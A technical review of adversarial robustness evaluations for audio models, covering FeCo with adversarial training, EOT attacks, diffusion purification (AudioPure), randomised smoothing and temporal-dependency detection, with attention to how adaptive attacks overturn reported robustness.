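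## An adversarially trained speaker recogniser with random feature clustering

A random defence gives the attacker a gradient that changes every time the model runs, so an attack can fail just because it followed too few noisy gradients. This happened with a speaker recogniser that Chen and colleagues trained adversarially and combined with random feature clustering. It kept 85.50% accuracy under a 100-step attack in their main test, but only 60.62% when they tuned the same attack more carefully.

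### Training AudioNet on PGD examples

AudioNet is a small convolutional network that takes 32 spectral features per frame and identifies the speaker from among those in its training data, here 251 people reading audiobooks. There are 25,652 recordings for training and 2,887 for testing, averaging about 12 seconds each. Chen and colleagues couldn't use ivector-PLDA, the recogniser from their other experiments, because its training is unsupervised.

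They took the speakers and the split of the recordings from *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, in which Jati, Hsu and colleagues had already trained such a network on PGD examples. Half of each training batch was clean speech and half was speech altered by ten-step PGD with ε = 0.002. They could not use more than ten steps because PGD training is slow.

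Jati and colleagues also tried two other defences. One trained the network on single-step adversarial examples, and the other penalised it when a small change in the sound caused a large change in its output. Under a single-step attack, the second defence had 44% accuracy, compared with 25% for the undefended model. Under 100-step PGD, both defences and a model trained with added white noise fell to 0%. The PGD-trained model still had 43% accuracy, so their claim that it was the best defence they tested is well supported.

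Chen and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data, while Jati and colleagues trained for 30. Chen and colleagues' plain adversarially trained model scored higher on most tests. The longer training may be the reason, although neither paper isolates its effect.

| Attack | Jati and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95.67% |
| One step, ε = 0.002 | 73% | 75.20% |
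| PGD, 10 steps, ε = 0.002 | 48% | 58.19% |
| PGD, 100 steps, ε = 0.002 | 43% | 53.83% |
| Smallest-perturbation attack, no fixed limit | 9% | 0% |

Plain adversarial training adds no extra component for an attacker to work around, so an adaptive test mostly means running the optimiser well. Jati and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work, but they varied the number of attack steps. Accuracy was about 48% after 10 steps, 45% after 20 and 43% after 100. They suggested that 20 to 30 steps might be enough to bring the perturbation to the limit of its budget, after which further steps would add little.

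The curve had flattened, but a stronger attack was still available. Both papers used a step size of ε/5 in their main tests. When Chen and colleagues kept 100 steps and reduced the step size to ε/40, the accuracy of plain AudioNet fell to 47.0%. They think smaller steps help because larger ones can make a sample keep jumping back and forth over a better value. Doubling the number of steps, the usual check for convergence, would not have revealed the stronger attack.

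The 47.0% comes from 1,000 randomly chosen test recordings, because tuning on all 2,887 would have taken too long. The sampling error is about three percentage points either way, too small to explain a drop of nearly seven. The 43% that Jati and colleagues reported is probably several points too high for the same reason.

### How the clustering works

Chen and colleagues call their random step feature compression, or FeCo. It takes the grid of spectral features, with one column per frame, and shortens it before the network sees it:

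1. For a recording of N frames, set the number of clusters K to 0.2 × N, rounded up.
2. Pick K frames at random as the starting centres.
3. Run k-means clustering, which assigns every frame to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its frames, and repeats.
4. Pass the K means to the network in place of the N frames.

FeCo reduces the roughly 100 frames in one second of speech to 20 means. Averaging similar frames may cancel some of the specific changes that an adversarial perturbation makes to each frame.

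The random starting centres affect which frames are grouped together. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 starting frames from 100, although many lead to similar clusters. An attacker can't try them all, but averaging over a sample may be enough.

Gradients can pass through FeCo. Once k-means has assigned the frames to clusters, each cluster's mean is an ordinary average, so every frame in a cluster of m frames receives 1/m of the gradient at that mean. The assignment has no useful derivative, but the attacker can treat it as fixed for one step. The clusters change on the next run, which changes the gradient.

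Without adversarial training, FeCo gave little protection. The ivector-PLDA recogniser's accuracy fell as low as 10.4% on PGD examples that were computed against the undefended model and then passed through FeCo. Chen and colleagues also designed an attack for FeCo. It computes an adversarial recording against the undefended model, then repeats every frame about five times. Clustering was meant to merge the copies and return the original frames. It returned almost the right frames, but in the wrong order, which varied with the random start. An attack that averaged the gradient over many random starts worked better.

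### Averaging over random draws

Expectation over transformation (EOT) changes what the attacker maximises. Let g_r be the random step with a particular draw r, which for FeCo is a choice of starting centres. The attacker looks for a perturbation that raises the loss on average over all draws:

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[L(\theta,\, g_r(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

As Athalye and colleagues point out, the gradient of this average equals the average of the gradients. The attacker can therefore estimate it from R independent draws:

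$$\nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[L(\theta,\, g_r(x+\delta),\, y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R} \nabla_\delta\, L(\theta,\, g_{r_j}(x+\delta),\, y)$$

PGD then uses the sign of this estimate and makes new draws at the next step. Here is an invented example with three audio samples and R = 4.

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, draw 1 | +0.9 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
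| Gradient, draw 2 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Gradient, draw 3 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Gradient, draw 4 | +0.6 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Average | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Direction of the step | Up | Down | Down |

An attacker who used only the first draw would move sample 3 the wrong way.

If the gradient for one sample has variance σ² between draws, the average of R draws has variance σ²/R, so the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√R. If the noise is normally distributed and the true average gradient is a tenth of σ, the chance of moving the sample in the right direction is Φ(0.1√R), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

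| Draws per step (R) | Chance of the right direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 50 | 76% |
| 275 | 95% |

With one draw, the attack is little better than random noise, but with 275 draws it moves steadily towards an error on the same model. A low R therefore makes a random defence look more robust than it is.

Improving the gradient estimate works better than repeating a weak attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* recommends averaging gradients over many queries at each step rather than averaging the results of many failed attacks. PGD also does some averaging across steps, because each step uses new random draws and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Small steps help the errors cancel, so the best step size, number of steps and R depend on one another.

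The number of draws an attack needs varies widely. For the image attack in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), going from one draw to five helped substantially, but going to ten added little. In *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a random image defence, accuracy at the largest budget still fell by more than six points between 10 and 20 draws. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy stabilised at about 50 draws when the defence added random noise to the waveform, and at about 275 for FeCo. An evaluator has to raise R for each defence until the result stops changing. In the *SpeakerGuard* code documentation, Chen, Zhao and colleagues include a sample attack on FeCo with five draws and five steps, and warn that it may not be strong enough.

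### From 85.50% to 60.62%

Chen and colleagues retrained AudioNet with FeCo inside it, using ten-step PGD with ten draws per step to generate the training examples. They did the same with other transformations. Their main tests used 50 draws for the random transformations and BPDA for rounding.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smallest-perturbation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
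| No defence | 99.06% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain adversarial training | 95.67% | 58.19% | 53.83% | 0% |
| With rounding | 95.74% | 72.12% | 64.08% | 0.7% |
| With added noise | 95.57% | 61.10% | 59.22% | 9.3% |
| With FeCo | 97.81% | 93.65% | 85.50% | 96.0% |

FeCo's last result in this table is a reason to doubt its large apparent lead. An attack with no fixed limit should nearly always succeed, but this one failed on 96% of recordings. The 85.50% was also well below the result for ten steps, which suggested that the search had not converged.

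Chen and colleagues then tuned the attack, a step many defence papers omit. They tried up to 300 draws and found that accuracy with FeCo was stable from about 275. They tried up to 200 steps and saw almost no change after 100. With 275 draws and 100 steps, they compared step sizes from ε/5 to ε/100. The attack was strongest at ε/20, which left 60.62% accuracy.

The first test had therefore overstated robust accuracy by about 25 points, which is more than FeCo's remaining advantage of 13.62 points over plain adversarial training (47.0%). The sampling error on that advantage is about four points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

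The evidence supports FeCo's lead over plain adversarial training, but not yet over added noise or rounding. In the main tests, added noise scored 59.22% and rounding 64.08%, close to FeCo's tuned result. Those two scores come from the full test set and an untuned step size, and tuning would probably lower both. Settling the comparison would require running the same search on all the transformations.

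Chen and colleagues also count the extra computation the attack requires as a benefit of FeCo. At the tuned settings, attacking one recording takes 275 × 100 = 27,500 evaluations of the model with FeCo, compared with 100 for the plain model. This would matter to someone attacking thousands of recordings, but it is a weak barrier for a single target because the attacker can run the draws for each step in parallel. Even run one after another, the 27,500 evaluations would take less than five minutes if each took a hundredth of a second.

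### What the tuning left untested

Chen and colleagues adjusted one setting at a time. They found that 100 steps were enough at a step size of ε/5, then kept that number while making the steps much smaller. At ε/100, 100 steps can move a sample by at most ε, but crossing the budget from one edge to the other takes 2ε. If noisy gradients sometimes push the sample backwards, it moves even less. The attack may have become weaker below ε/20 because it ran out of steps. Nobody has published a test with 1,000 or more small steps.

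The optimiser may matter more than the number of draws. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) studied an image classifier that applies a random series of transformations to each picture. The classifier was 89% accurate on clean images from a ten-class dataset, 70.79% accurate under a standard EOT attack, and 6.34% accurate under their improved attack.

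They made three changes to the attack. First, they averaged the classifier's raw scores over the draws before computing the loss, and used a loss that measures the gap between the best wrong class and the right one. Second, they gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections. Third, they used momentum, which averages out noise by carrying part of each step's direction into later steps. Accuracy fell to 23% with momentum alone and to 51% with the other two changes alone. Even the improved attack needed more than 1,000 steps before its results levelled off.

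Changing the loss alone seems unlikely to help much against FeCo. Chen and colleagues also ran PGD with a loss based on the gap between scores, and accuracy was still 86.11% after 100 steps, about the same as with standard PGD. Momentum is more promising because it addresses the noise directly.

Sitawarin and colleagues combined their random transformations with adversarial training, as Chen and colleagues did with FeCo. The combination was less robust than adversarial training alone, at 8.68% compared with 37.10% on the ten-class dataset and 41.30% compared with 45.30% on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to the attack used in training, which was too weak to find good adversarial examples against a random model. FeCo's training may have had the same problem, because its inner attack used ten draws per step and a reliable test needed 275.

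Chen and colleagues instead attribute the gain to better generalisation, because random clustering exposes the network to more varied training data. The rise in clean accuracy from 95.67% to 97.81% fits this explanation. But the network also clusters frames at random during testing, so some of the gain could come from noisy gradients. An evaluator could separate the two effects by fixing the random starting centres during testing and giving them to the attacker. If accuracy stayed near 60%, the gain would come from the trained weights, but if it fell to 47% or lower, the gain would depend on unpredictable clustering.

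An evaluator of a random defence also has to decide how many attempts an attacker gets. Robust accuracy usually measures the average result over random draws, which is appropriate if the attacker submits a recording only once. But someone trying to get past a voice login may be able to submit the same recording repeatedly. If the model identifies an adversarial recording correctly nine times out of ten, an attacker with ten attempts has a 65% chance of causing at least one error. Sitawarin and colleagues say that repeated attempts may be the more realistic threat in some settings, but that they call for a different attack from EOT.

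### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training at ε = 0.002 prepares a model for changes that are small at every sample, but other kinds of change can be just as damaging.

Kenansville, the black-box attack that removes components of a recording, needs only the recogniser's decision and uses a binary search to find how much to remove. Accuracy under the attack was 0.03% (one recording out of 2,887) with or without plain adversarial training. Chen and colleagues tried adding Kenansville examples to the training data, but this didn't improve robustness to the attack and significantly reduced accuracy on clean speech.

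Kenansville produces noticeably distorted recordings. On the undefended ivector-PLDA recogniser, their average SNR was 8.73 dB, so the change had about 13% of the speech's power. Kenansville therefore doesn't refute a claim about robustness at ε = 0.002, but does refute any broader claim that the model resists adversarial audio.

With FeCo, accuracy under Kenansville was 39.94%, and with added noise it was 39.80%. When decisions are random, a single lucky answer from the recogniser can send a binary search in the wrong direction. The attacker could query the recogniser several times at each setting and take the majority answer. Kenansville can also remove any amount of the signal, so its 40% failure rate reflects the limits of the search more than the robustness of the model.

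The smallest-perturbation attack measures a change by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all samples. It can therefore change a few samples by a large amount, which the limit of 0.002 per sample forbids. The attack reduced plain adversarially trained AudioNet to 0% accuracy with an average SNR of 36.96 dB. Its perturbations were quieter overall than the PGD perturbations in the researchers' ivector-PLDA tests, which had SNRs of 31 to 33 dB. Jati and colleagues had seen the same weakness, with 9% accuracy, and thought it was probably because training had used only the per-sample limit.

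Success against FeCo depended on the attack's confidence setting, which controls how far the wrong speaker's score must exceed the right one's. At the low value used in the main tests, a new clustering can easily undo the attack. When Chen and colleagues raised the value from 1 to 25, the attack succeeded almost every time.

The perturbation was then much louder, with an SNR of 15.61 dB, which means its amplitude was about a sixth of the speech's. This was about 12 times the amplitude used against plain adversarial training and about 100 times that used against the undefended model, where the SNR was 55.87 dB. Chen and colleagues describe the SNR as three times smaller than the undefended model's, which understates the difference because decibels are logarithmic. The result is good evidence that FeCo makes the known attack more audible. It doesn't establish the smallest perturbation that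 would work, because a better optimiser might reach the same confidence with less noise.

### The lack of independent tests

No independent attack on adversarially trained AudioNet with FeCo appears to have been published since 2022. Later work has mostly tested simpler transformations. *QFA2SR* (2023), which computes attacks on stand-in speaker recognisers and plays them to the target, tests rounding, added noise, two kinds of smoothing, downsampling and two filters. Each either failed to stop the attack or made the recogniser reject too many genuine speakers. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) follows Chen and colleagues' settings for its adversarial training baseline, but the only input transformations it compares against are smoothing, downsampling and filters.

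The code for such a test is public. SpeakerGuard includes FeCo, PGD training and EOT, but the only trained models it provides are ivector-PLDA and a similar system, so an evaluator would have to retrain AudioNet with FeCo. Attacking 1,000 recordings for 1,000 steps each, with 275 draws per step, would then take 275 million evaluations, ten times as many as the tuned attack that left accuracy at 60.62%.

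## Diffusion purification compared with adversarial training on spoken digits

Adversarial training changes a recogniser's weights, so a defender has to repeat it for every new model. Diffusion purification leaves the weights alone and tries to remove the perturbation from each recording before the recogniser processes it. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu et al., 2023) applies this method to audio in a defence called AudioPure. AudioPure kept 84% accuracy on spoken digits under a 100-step attack, compared with 71% for adversarial training. Later attacks on similar image defences give reason to doubt that lead.

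### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from data. It usually generates new data by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. AudioPure starts from a real recording instead and uses DiffWave, a published diffusion model of spoken digits:

1. Mix the recording x with random Gaussian noise z.
2. Run n reverse steps. In each step, DiffWave estimates the noise in the waveform, and AudioPure subtracts part of the estimate and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
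3. Pass the result to the unchanged classifier, which computes a mel spectrogram and names the digit.

The mixture in the first stage is

$$x_n = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\, x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\, z, \qquad \bar\alpha_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-\beta_i)$$

where βᵢ sets how much noise step i adds. DiffWave's full schedule has 200 steps, but AudioPure uses only three by default. The first three values of β are 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003, so the noise has a root-mean-square level of about 0.024.

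The purification noise has a standard deviation of 0.024 per sample, twelve times the usual attack budget of ε = 0.002, but this comparison makes the defence look stronger than it is. An attacker coordinates the changes to all 16,000 samples in a one-second clip. If each sample moves by 0.002, the L2 norm of the perturbation is 0.002 × √16,000 = 0.253. Random noise spreads over 16,000 independent directions, and its component along the attacker's direction is typically only 0.024. The perturbation is therefore about ten times as large as the noise in that direction.

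Wu and colleagues prove that clean and adversarial recordings become statistically harder to tell apart as the noise increases. The theorem doesn't establish how much accuracy a classifier recovers. The noise also hides the speech, and their results under ten-step PGD show this trade-off.

| Budget ε | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 94% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
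| 0.008 | 27% | 85% | 84% | 68% |
| 0.016 | 0% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

### The spoken-digit test

The main comparison used PGD with two kinds of budget, ε = 0.002 per sample and an L2 norm of 0.253. It also included the black-box attack FAKEBOB. Adversarial training used ten-step PGD examples at ε = 0.002.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 10 steps, ε = 0.002 | PGD, 100 steps, ε = 0.002 | PGD, 100 steps, L2 | FAKEBOB |
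|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Smoothing, downsampling or filtering (five versions) | 99–100% | 2–6% | 1% | 0% | 16–24% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 86% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 89% | 84% | 84% | 86% |

The paper doesn't report how many clips the researchers attacked. If they attacked 100, which would fit the whole-number percentages, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way for the 84% and nine for the 71%.

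Some of the usual checks favour AudioPure. Accuracy hardly changed beyond 70 PGD steps. With five reverse diffusion steps, accuracy fell from 82% at ε = 0.01 to 42% at 0.03 and 0% at 0.05, so the attack grew stronger with a larger budget.

The results under the L2 budget are less reassuring. That budget, 0.253, is just large enough to include every perturbation that the per-sample budget allows, and it also includes many others. True accuracy under the L2 budget therefore can't be higher, and is probably lower. Measured accuracy was six points lower for adversarial training and 22 points lower (49% compared with 71%) for a version of the defence that purifies the spectrogram instead of the waveform. For AudioPure it was the same under both budgets, which could mean that the L2 budget allowed no stronger attacks or that the search failed to find them.

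The results with FAKEBOB, an attack that estimates gradients, raise a similar doubt about AudioPure. The adversarially trained model's accuracy was 92% under FAKEBOB and 71% under an attack with the real gradients, a difference of 21 points. For AudioPure the difference was two points. Such a small gap could mean that AudioPure masks its gradients, but a defence that removed most adversarial examples would also show one.

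AudioPure did less well on a second dataset, which has four spoken keywords in recordings of up to 1.92 seconds. With two reverse steps, it scored 61% under only ten steps of PGD. That experiment had no adversarially trained model for comparison.

### Gradients through the denoiser

A PGD attack on the whole system has to backpropagate through every reverse step, and ordinary backpropagation stores the network's intermediate values at each one. DiffPure, the image defence that AudioPure adapts, takes dozens of steps, so the full gradient is difficult to compute within memory limits, as *ADBM* (2024) explains.

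Wu and colleagues avoided this storage by using the adjoint method, which treats the reverse steps as an approximation to a continuous process described by a stochastic differential equation. Starting from the purified output, the method solves a second equation in the opposite direction, reconstructing the earlier waveforms and updating the gradient as it goes.

The adjoint method gives the exact gradient only in the limit of infinitely small steps. For example, if a denoising step shrinks a value by 10%, from 1 to 0.9, the adjoint method reverses the step using the rate of change at 0.9 and reconstructs the earlier value as 0.99. It then takes the network's derivative at 0.99, although the defence ran the network at 1. Even a small error like this can matter, because a network's derivative can change considerably over a short distance, and the errors can accumulate over many steps.

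Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested DiffPure against attacks that computed gradients in different ways, using 512 CIFAR-10 images, 200 PGD steps and 20 random draws per step. DiffPure kept 81.5% accuracy under BPDA, which treats the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients, and 74.4% with adjoint gradients. Accuracy fell to 46.8% when they computed gradients through a shorter denoising process, which removes the same total noise as the full one but is small enough for direct backpropagation.

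They found the same problem with SODEF, a defence that doesn't use diffusion. Its accuracy was 57.8% under attacks that used adjoint gradients, which looked like an improvement on the 53.7% of the classifier alone. Under attacks that used direct backpropagation, its accuracy was 49.3%, so the defence had made the classifier easier to attack.

Programming errors can also make a full gradient wrong. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) examined checkpointing code, which saves memory by storing only the image between steps and recomputing the rest. In some implementations, rounding could give the denoiser slightly different time values on the forward and backward passes. Others left out part of the path from the input to the loss. After they corrected these errors, DiffPure's accuracy under an existing attack fell from 22.7% to 10.2%.

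### Averaging and repeated attempts

The attack they reran comes from *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which argues that averaging gradients over random draws, as EOT does, can mislead the attacker. Suppose that brightening a pixel would let an image fool two of ten random passes, and that each of those two has a gradient of +4 for the pixel. The other eight passes resist the attack and have gradients of −1.5. The average is −0.4, so EOT darkens the pixel, even though an attacker who needs only one success should brighten it. DiffHammer instead concentrates on the vulnerable passes.

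Kassis and colleagues dispute this explanation. They argue that correct gradients let an attacker change how the denoiser behaves on all passes, so no fixed group of passes is resistant. When they scored both attacks by majority vote over ten passes, DiffPure kept 38.3% accuracy against DiffHammer and 39.5% against plain averaging, a difference of three images. Against another diffusion defence, DiffHammer did clearly worse than plain averaging.

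But when one failure in ten passes counted as a successful attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 10.2% under DiffHammer and 17.2% under plain averaging. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance. With 256 images, the gap is about 2.3 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent, so the argument about averaging isn't settled.

According to both papers, running the defence once on each finished adversarial example is a poor test. Very different defences can have the same single-pass accuracy of 84%, as these invented cases show.

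| Chance that a clip fools one pass | One pass correct | All ten passes correct | Majority of eleven correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% for every clip | 84% | 17.5% | Over 99% |
| 5% for four-fifths of clips, 60% for the rest | 84% | 48% | 85% |
| 100% for 16% of clips, 0% for the rest | 84% | 84% | 84% |

In the first case, an attacker who submits the same clip ten times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82.5%. A voice login can limit the number of attempts by locking the account after a few failures, but a filter that checks uploaded recordings may have no such limit. Taking a majority vote protects the first system almost completely against these clips, but an attacker could optimise new ones against the vote.

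Wu and colleagues do not describe repeated passes, so nobody can tell which row AudioPure resembles. An evaluator could find out with little compute by running the existing adversarial clips through the defence ten times, without computing a new attack. The paper does include a test with EOT, in which averaging over more draws barely changed the accuracy. But averaging removes only random error, so more draws would not correct a systematic error in the adjoint method's gradient.

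### Evidence from audio

Kassis and colleagues expect speech purification to have the same weaknesses, but they tested only images. Adjoint errors may be smaller in AudioPure because they accumulate over only three reverse steps. With so few steps, an attacker also has little need for the adjoint approximation and can backpropagate through the steps directly or use checkpointing.

The running time looks manageable. AudioPure takes about one second to process a one-second clip on an RTX 3090 graphics card. If a gradient takes three times as long, 100 PGD steps with 20 draws each would take less than two hours per clip. Attacking 100 clips would take about a week on one card, and less if the card processed several draws at once.

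No published evaluation of this kind on spoken digits appears to exist. An undated student project page, *Diffusion-based Defences for Adversarial Audio*, reports a rerun of AudioPure, apparently on 100 clips and repeated five times. Accuracy under 100-step PGD was 63% with a per-sample limit and 29.2% with an L2 limit, both lower than the figures Wu and colleagues report for adversarial training. However, the page gives neither the budgets nor the gradient method, so the results justify repeating the experiment but do not refute the 84%.

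Better-documented evidence comes from speaker verification, where a system accepts or rejects a claimed identity. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, asked whether AudioPure needs its reverse steps. Using 4,000 trials, they measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. The attack took 50 gradient steps with momentum.

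| System | Attack that ignores the defence | Attack through the defence |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.35% | – |
| AudioPure, one step | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Added noise only | 3.80–4.05% | 41.60% |

When the attack ignored the defence, noise alone worked about as well as the complete AudioPure pipeline. Bai and colleagues conclude that most of AudioPure's robustness comes from the added noise. Their adaptive test is evidence against this, because removing the denoiser while keeping the noise at nearly the same level raised the error rate from 10.40% to 41.60%.

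That difference may arise because the denoiser removes perturbations that the noise leaves intact, or because it makes the gradient harder to follow. The second explanation is hard to rule out because Bai and colleagues describe no averaging over random draws. One test would be to optimise recordings against added noise alone and then run them through AudioPure. If they caused more errors than the direct attack, the 10.40% would reflect a weak search.

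Oddly, the recordings that produced 41.60% errors with noise produced only 2.40% once Bai and colleagues removed the noise. The attack may have exploited how the recogniser behaves in noise, or it may have fitted particular noise draws. Scoring each recording on many fresh draws would show which.

Audio researchers still use weaker attacks on purification when full gradients take a lot of compute. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) describes a defense for synthetic-speech detectors that purifies strongly only when a light purification changes the detector's score by an unusual amount. Because backpropagating through the purifier took too much compute, the adaptive attack used BPDA, with the identity replacing the purifier in the backward pass, for 20 steps with eight draws per step. DiffPure looked most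 robust under this same substitution in Lee and Kim's tests.

Even this attack raised error rates considerably. Kayhan and Yan add together the equal error rates on clean and attacked speech. For one detector, the total was 5.6% when the attacks ignored the defence and 25% when the attack accounted for it, although the second test used fewer recordings and only one of the three original attacks. Simple rounding did better on that detector, with a total of 20%. The claim that the defence "remains effective" therefore needs a test with full gradients.

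### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

A better attack could lower any of these accuracy figures. Randomised smoothing gives a minimum accuracy that holds against any attack whose perturbation stays within a stated radius. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of a recording, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer.

Suppose that the classifier names the right digit for a share p of the noisy copies. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the recording, the new share is at least

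$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The right digit keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which is true whenever the L2 norm of δ is smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The guarantee works because noisy copies of the original and altered recordings overlap. A small perturbation only slightly changes how likely each noisy waveform is. The formula gives the worst outcome for any classifier with the same p and requires no assumptions about the network or the attacker's optimiser. The evaluator must estimate p from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty.

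At σ = 0.5, a classifier must be right on about 69% of noisy copies to certify a radius of 0.25. Wu and colleagues compared three classifiers at this noise level, using 100,000 copies. The table gives the share of recordings each classifies correctly with a guarantee out to the stated radius.

| Classifier | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30% | 21% | 12% | 4% | 3% |
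| Trained on noisy speech | 49% | 39% | 33% | 14% | 3% |
| Standard, after diffusion denoising | 45% | 40% | 35% | 21% | 13% |

A radius of 0.25 covers every perturbation of up to 0.00198 per sample in a one-second clip, which is almost the main test's full budget. The 40% is therefore a proven minimum at nearly the same ε as AudioPure's 84%, but the two figures come from different systems. The certified version uses about twenty times as much noise, removes it in a single step, and takes a vote over thousands of copies. For speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.06, the noise would be 18 dB louder than the voice, which helps explain why accuracy is only 45% even at radius 0.

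AudioPure's usual noise level of 0.024 is too low to certify the full budget of 0.253. Even if the classifier were right on all 100,000 noisy copies, the guaranteed radius would be only about 0.09. At the radius that matters most here, diffusion is not clearly better than training on noisy speech, with an advantage of one percentage point. The advantage grows to ten points at a radius of 1.5.

Transcription is harder to certify because noisy copies of a sentence rarely produce identical transcripts. If each word in a 20-word sentence has an independent 95% chance of being right, about 36% of the transcripts will be completely correct, which is less than a majority even though each word is usually right.

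Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, address this by cleaning the noisy copies with speech enhancement and combining the transcripts with ROVER, which aligns them and votes on each word. They report that their strongest version withstood adaptive attacks with inaudible perturbations and failed only at very high distortion. The guarantee for single labels doesn't carry over directly to this vote, because a perturbation can also change how the words align, so the evidence for the method's robustness still comes from failed attacks.

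## Three defences of speech recognisers: temporal dependency, WaveGuard and Dompteur

A transcript carries more information than a digit or a speaker's name, so a defender can check it for consistency. Two defences of speech recognisers, temporal dependency and WaveGuard, transcribe each recording twice, the second time in an altered form, and reject it if the transcripts disagree. Dompteur accepts every recording but removes sound that people can't hear, so that an attack has to use sound they can hear. Each defence's developers attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked, but only temporal dependency appears to have faced such attacks from anyone else.

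Detectors need a different measure from robust accuracy. A detector gives each recording a score, and the defender rejects recordings that score above a chosen threshold. Papers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random adversarial clip scores higher than a random ordinary one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would reject far too many ordinary users, so it doesn't measure how many attacks get through at the threshold in use.

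### Temporal dependency

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, proposed a check that needs no retraining. It transcribes the first half of a recording on its own and counts the word errors between that text and the same length of text from the start of the full transcript. For one ordinary clip, the full transcript began "then good bye said the rats" and the first half gave "then good bye said the raps". An adversarial clip was transcribed in full as "this is an adversarial example", but its first half gave "thes on adequate".

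The recogniser tested, DeepSpeech, reads a clip both forwards and backwards, so its output for the first half depends partly on the second half. A perturbation optimised on the whole clip can rely on that dependence. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the temporal dependency check had an AUC of 0.936 on one dataset and 0.930 on another, with 50 clips from each.

Yang and colleagues then tried three adaptive attacks. The first changed only the first half of the clip and succeeded 2% of the time. The second attacked the two halves separately and joined them, but the joined clip no longer produced the target phrase. The third, the combination attack, altered the clip so that the whole would be transcribed as the target phrase and the first part as the start of that phrase. The table gives the detector's AUC under this attack. The attacker optimised for one or more fractions of the clip, and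 the defender either always cut the clip in half or picked a random fraction between 0.2 and 0.8.

| Fractions the attacker optimised for | Defender uses 1/2 | Defender picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.801 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.785 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.701 | 0.742 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| Random | 0.880 | 0.873 |

An attacker who knew the fraction lowered the AUC to 0.607, or to 0.518 if the detector counted character errors instead of word errors, so the claim to resist adaptive attacks depends on the defender choosing the fraction at random. In their summary of the adaptive tests, Yang and colleagues report the AUC of 0.873 against an attacker who also chose at random, and they conclude that the random version appears robust in all cases. But an attacker who optimised for five fractions at once lowered the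 AUC to 0.734, and it fell with every fraction added. All five were 1/2 or larger, while the defender chose a fraction below 1/2 half of the time.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a complete break of the random version, using almost the same loss as the combination attack:

$$\ell(x+\delta,\, t) + \ell\big((x+\delta)_{k},\, t_{k}\big)$$

Here ℓ is the recogniser's loss, t the target phrase, and (x+δ)ₖ the first part of the altered clip. If that part currently transcribes to 12 characters, tₖ is the first 12 characters of the target. Tramèr and colleagues required the attack to work for the fractions 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 together, and found that it then worked for the fractions in between. Every clip produced the target phrase and passed the check. The median perturbation changed no sample by more than 46 on the 16-bit scale, or 0.0014 on the scale from −1 to 1.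 This is 1 dB more than the 41 needed for the undefended recogniser.

It isn't clear why the original attack did so much worse. Tramèr and colleagues first suspected that it needed separate weights for the two parts of the loss, but their own attack succeeded with a single weight. One detail that mattered was aiming the first part of the clip at the start of the target phrase, because aiming it at the full clip's current transcription would make the two goals conflict. Yang and colleagues did not release their attack code, so nobody could check it for errors.

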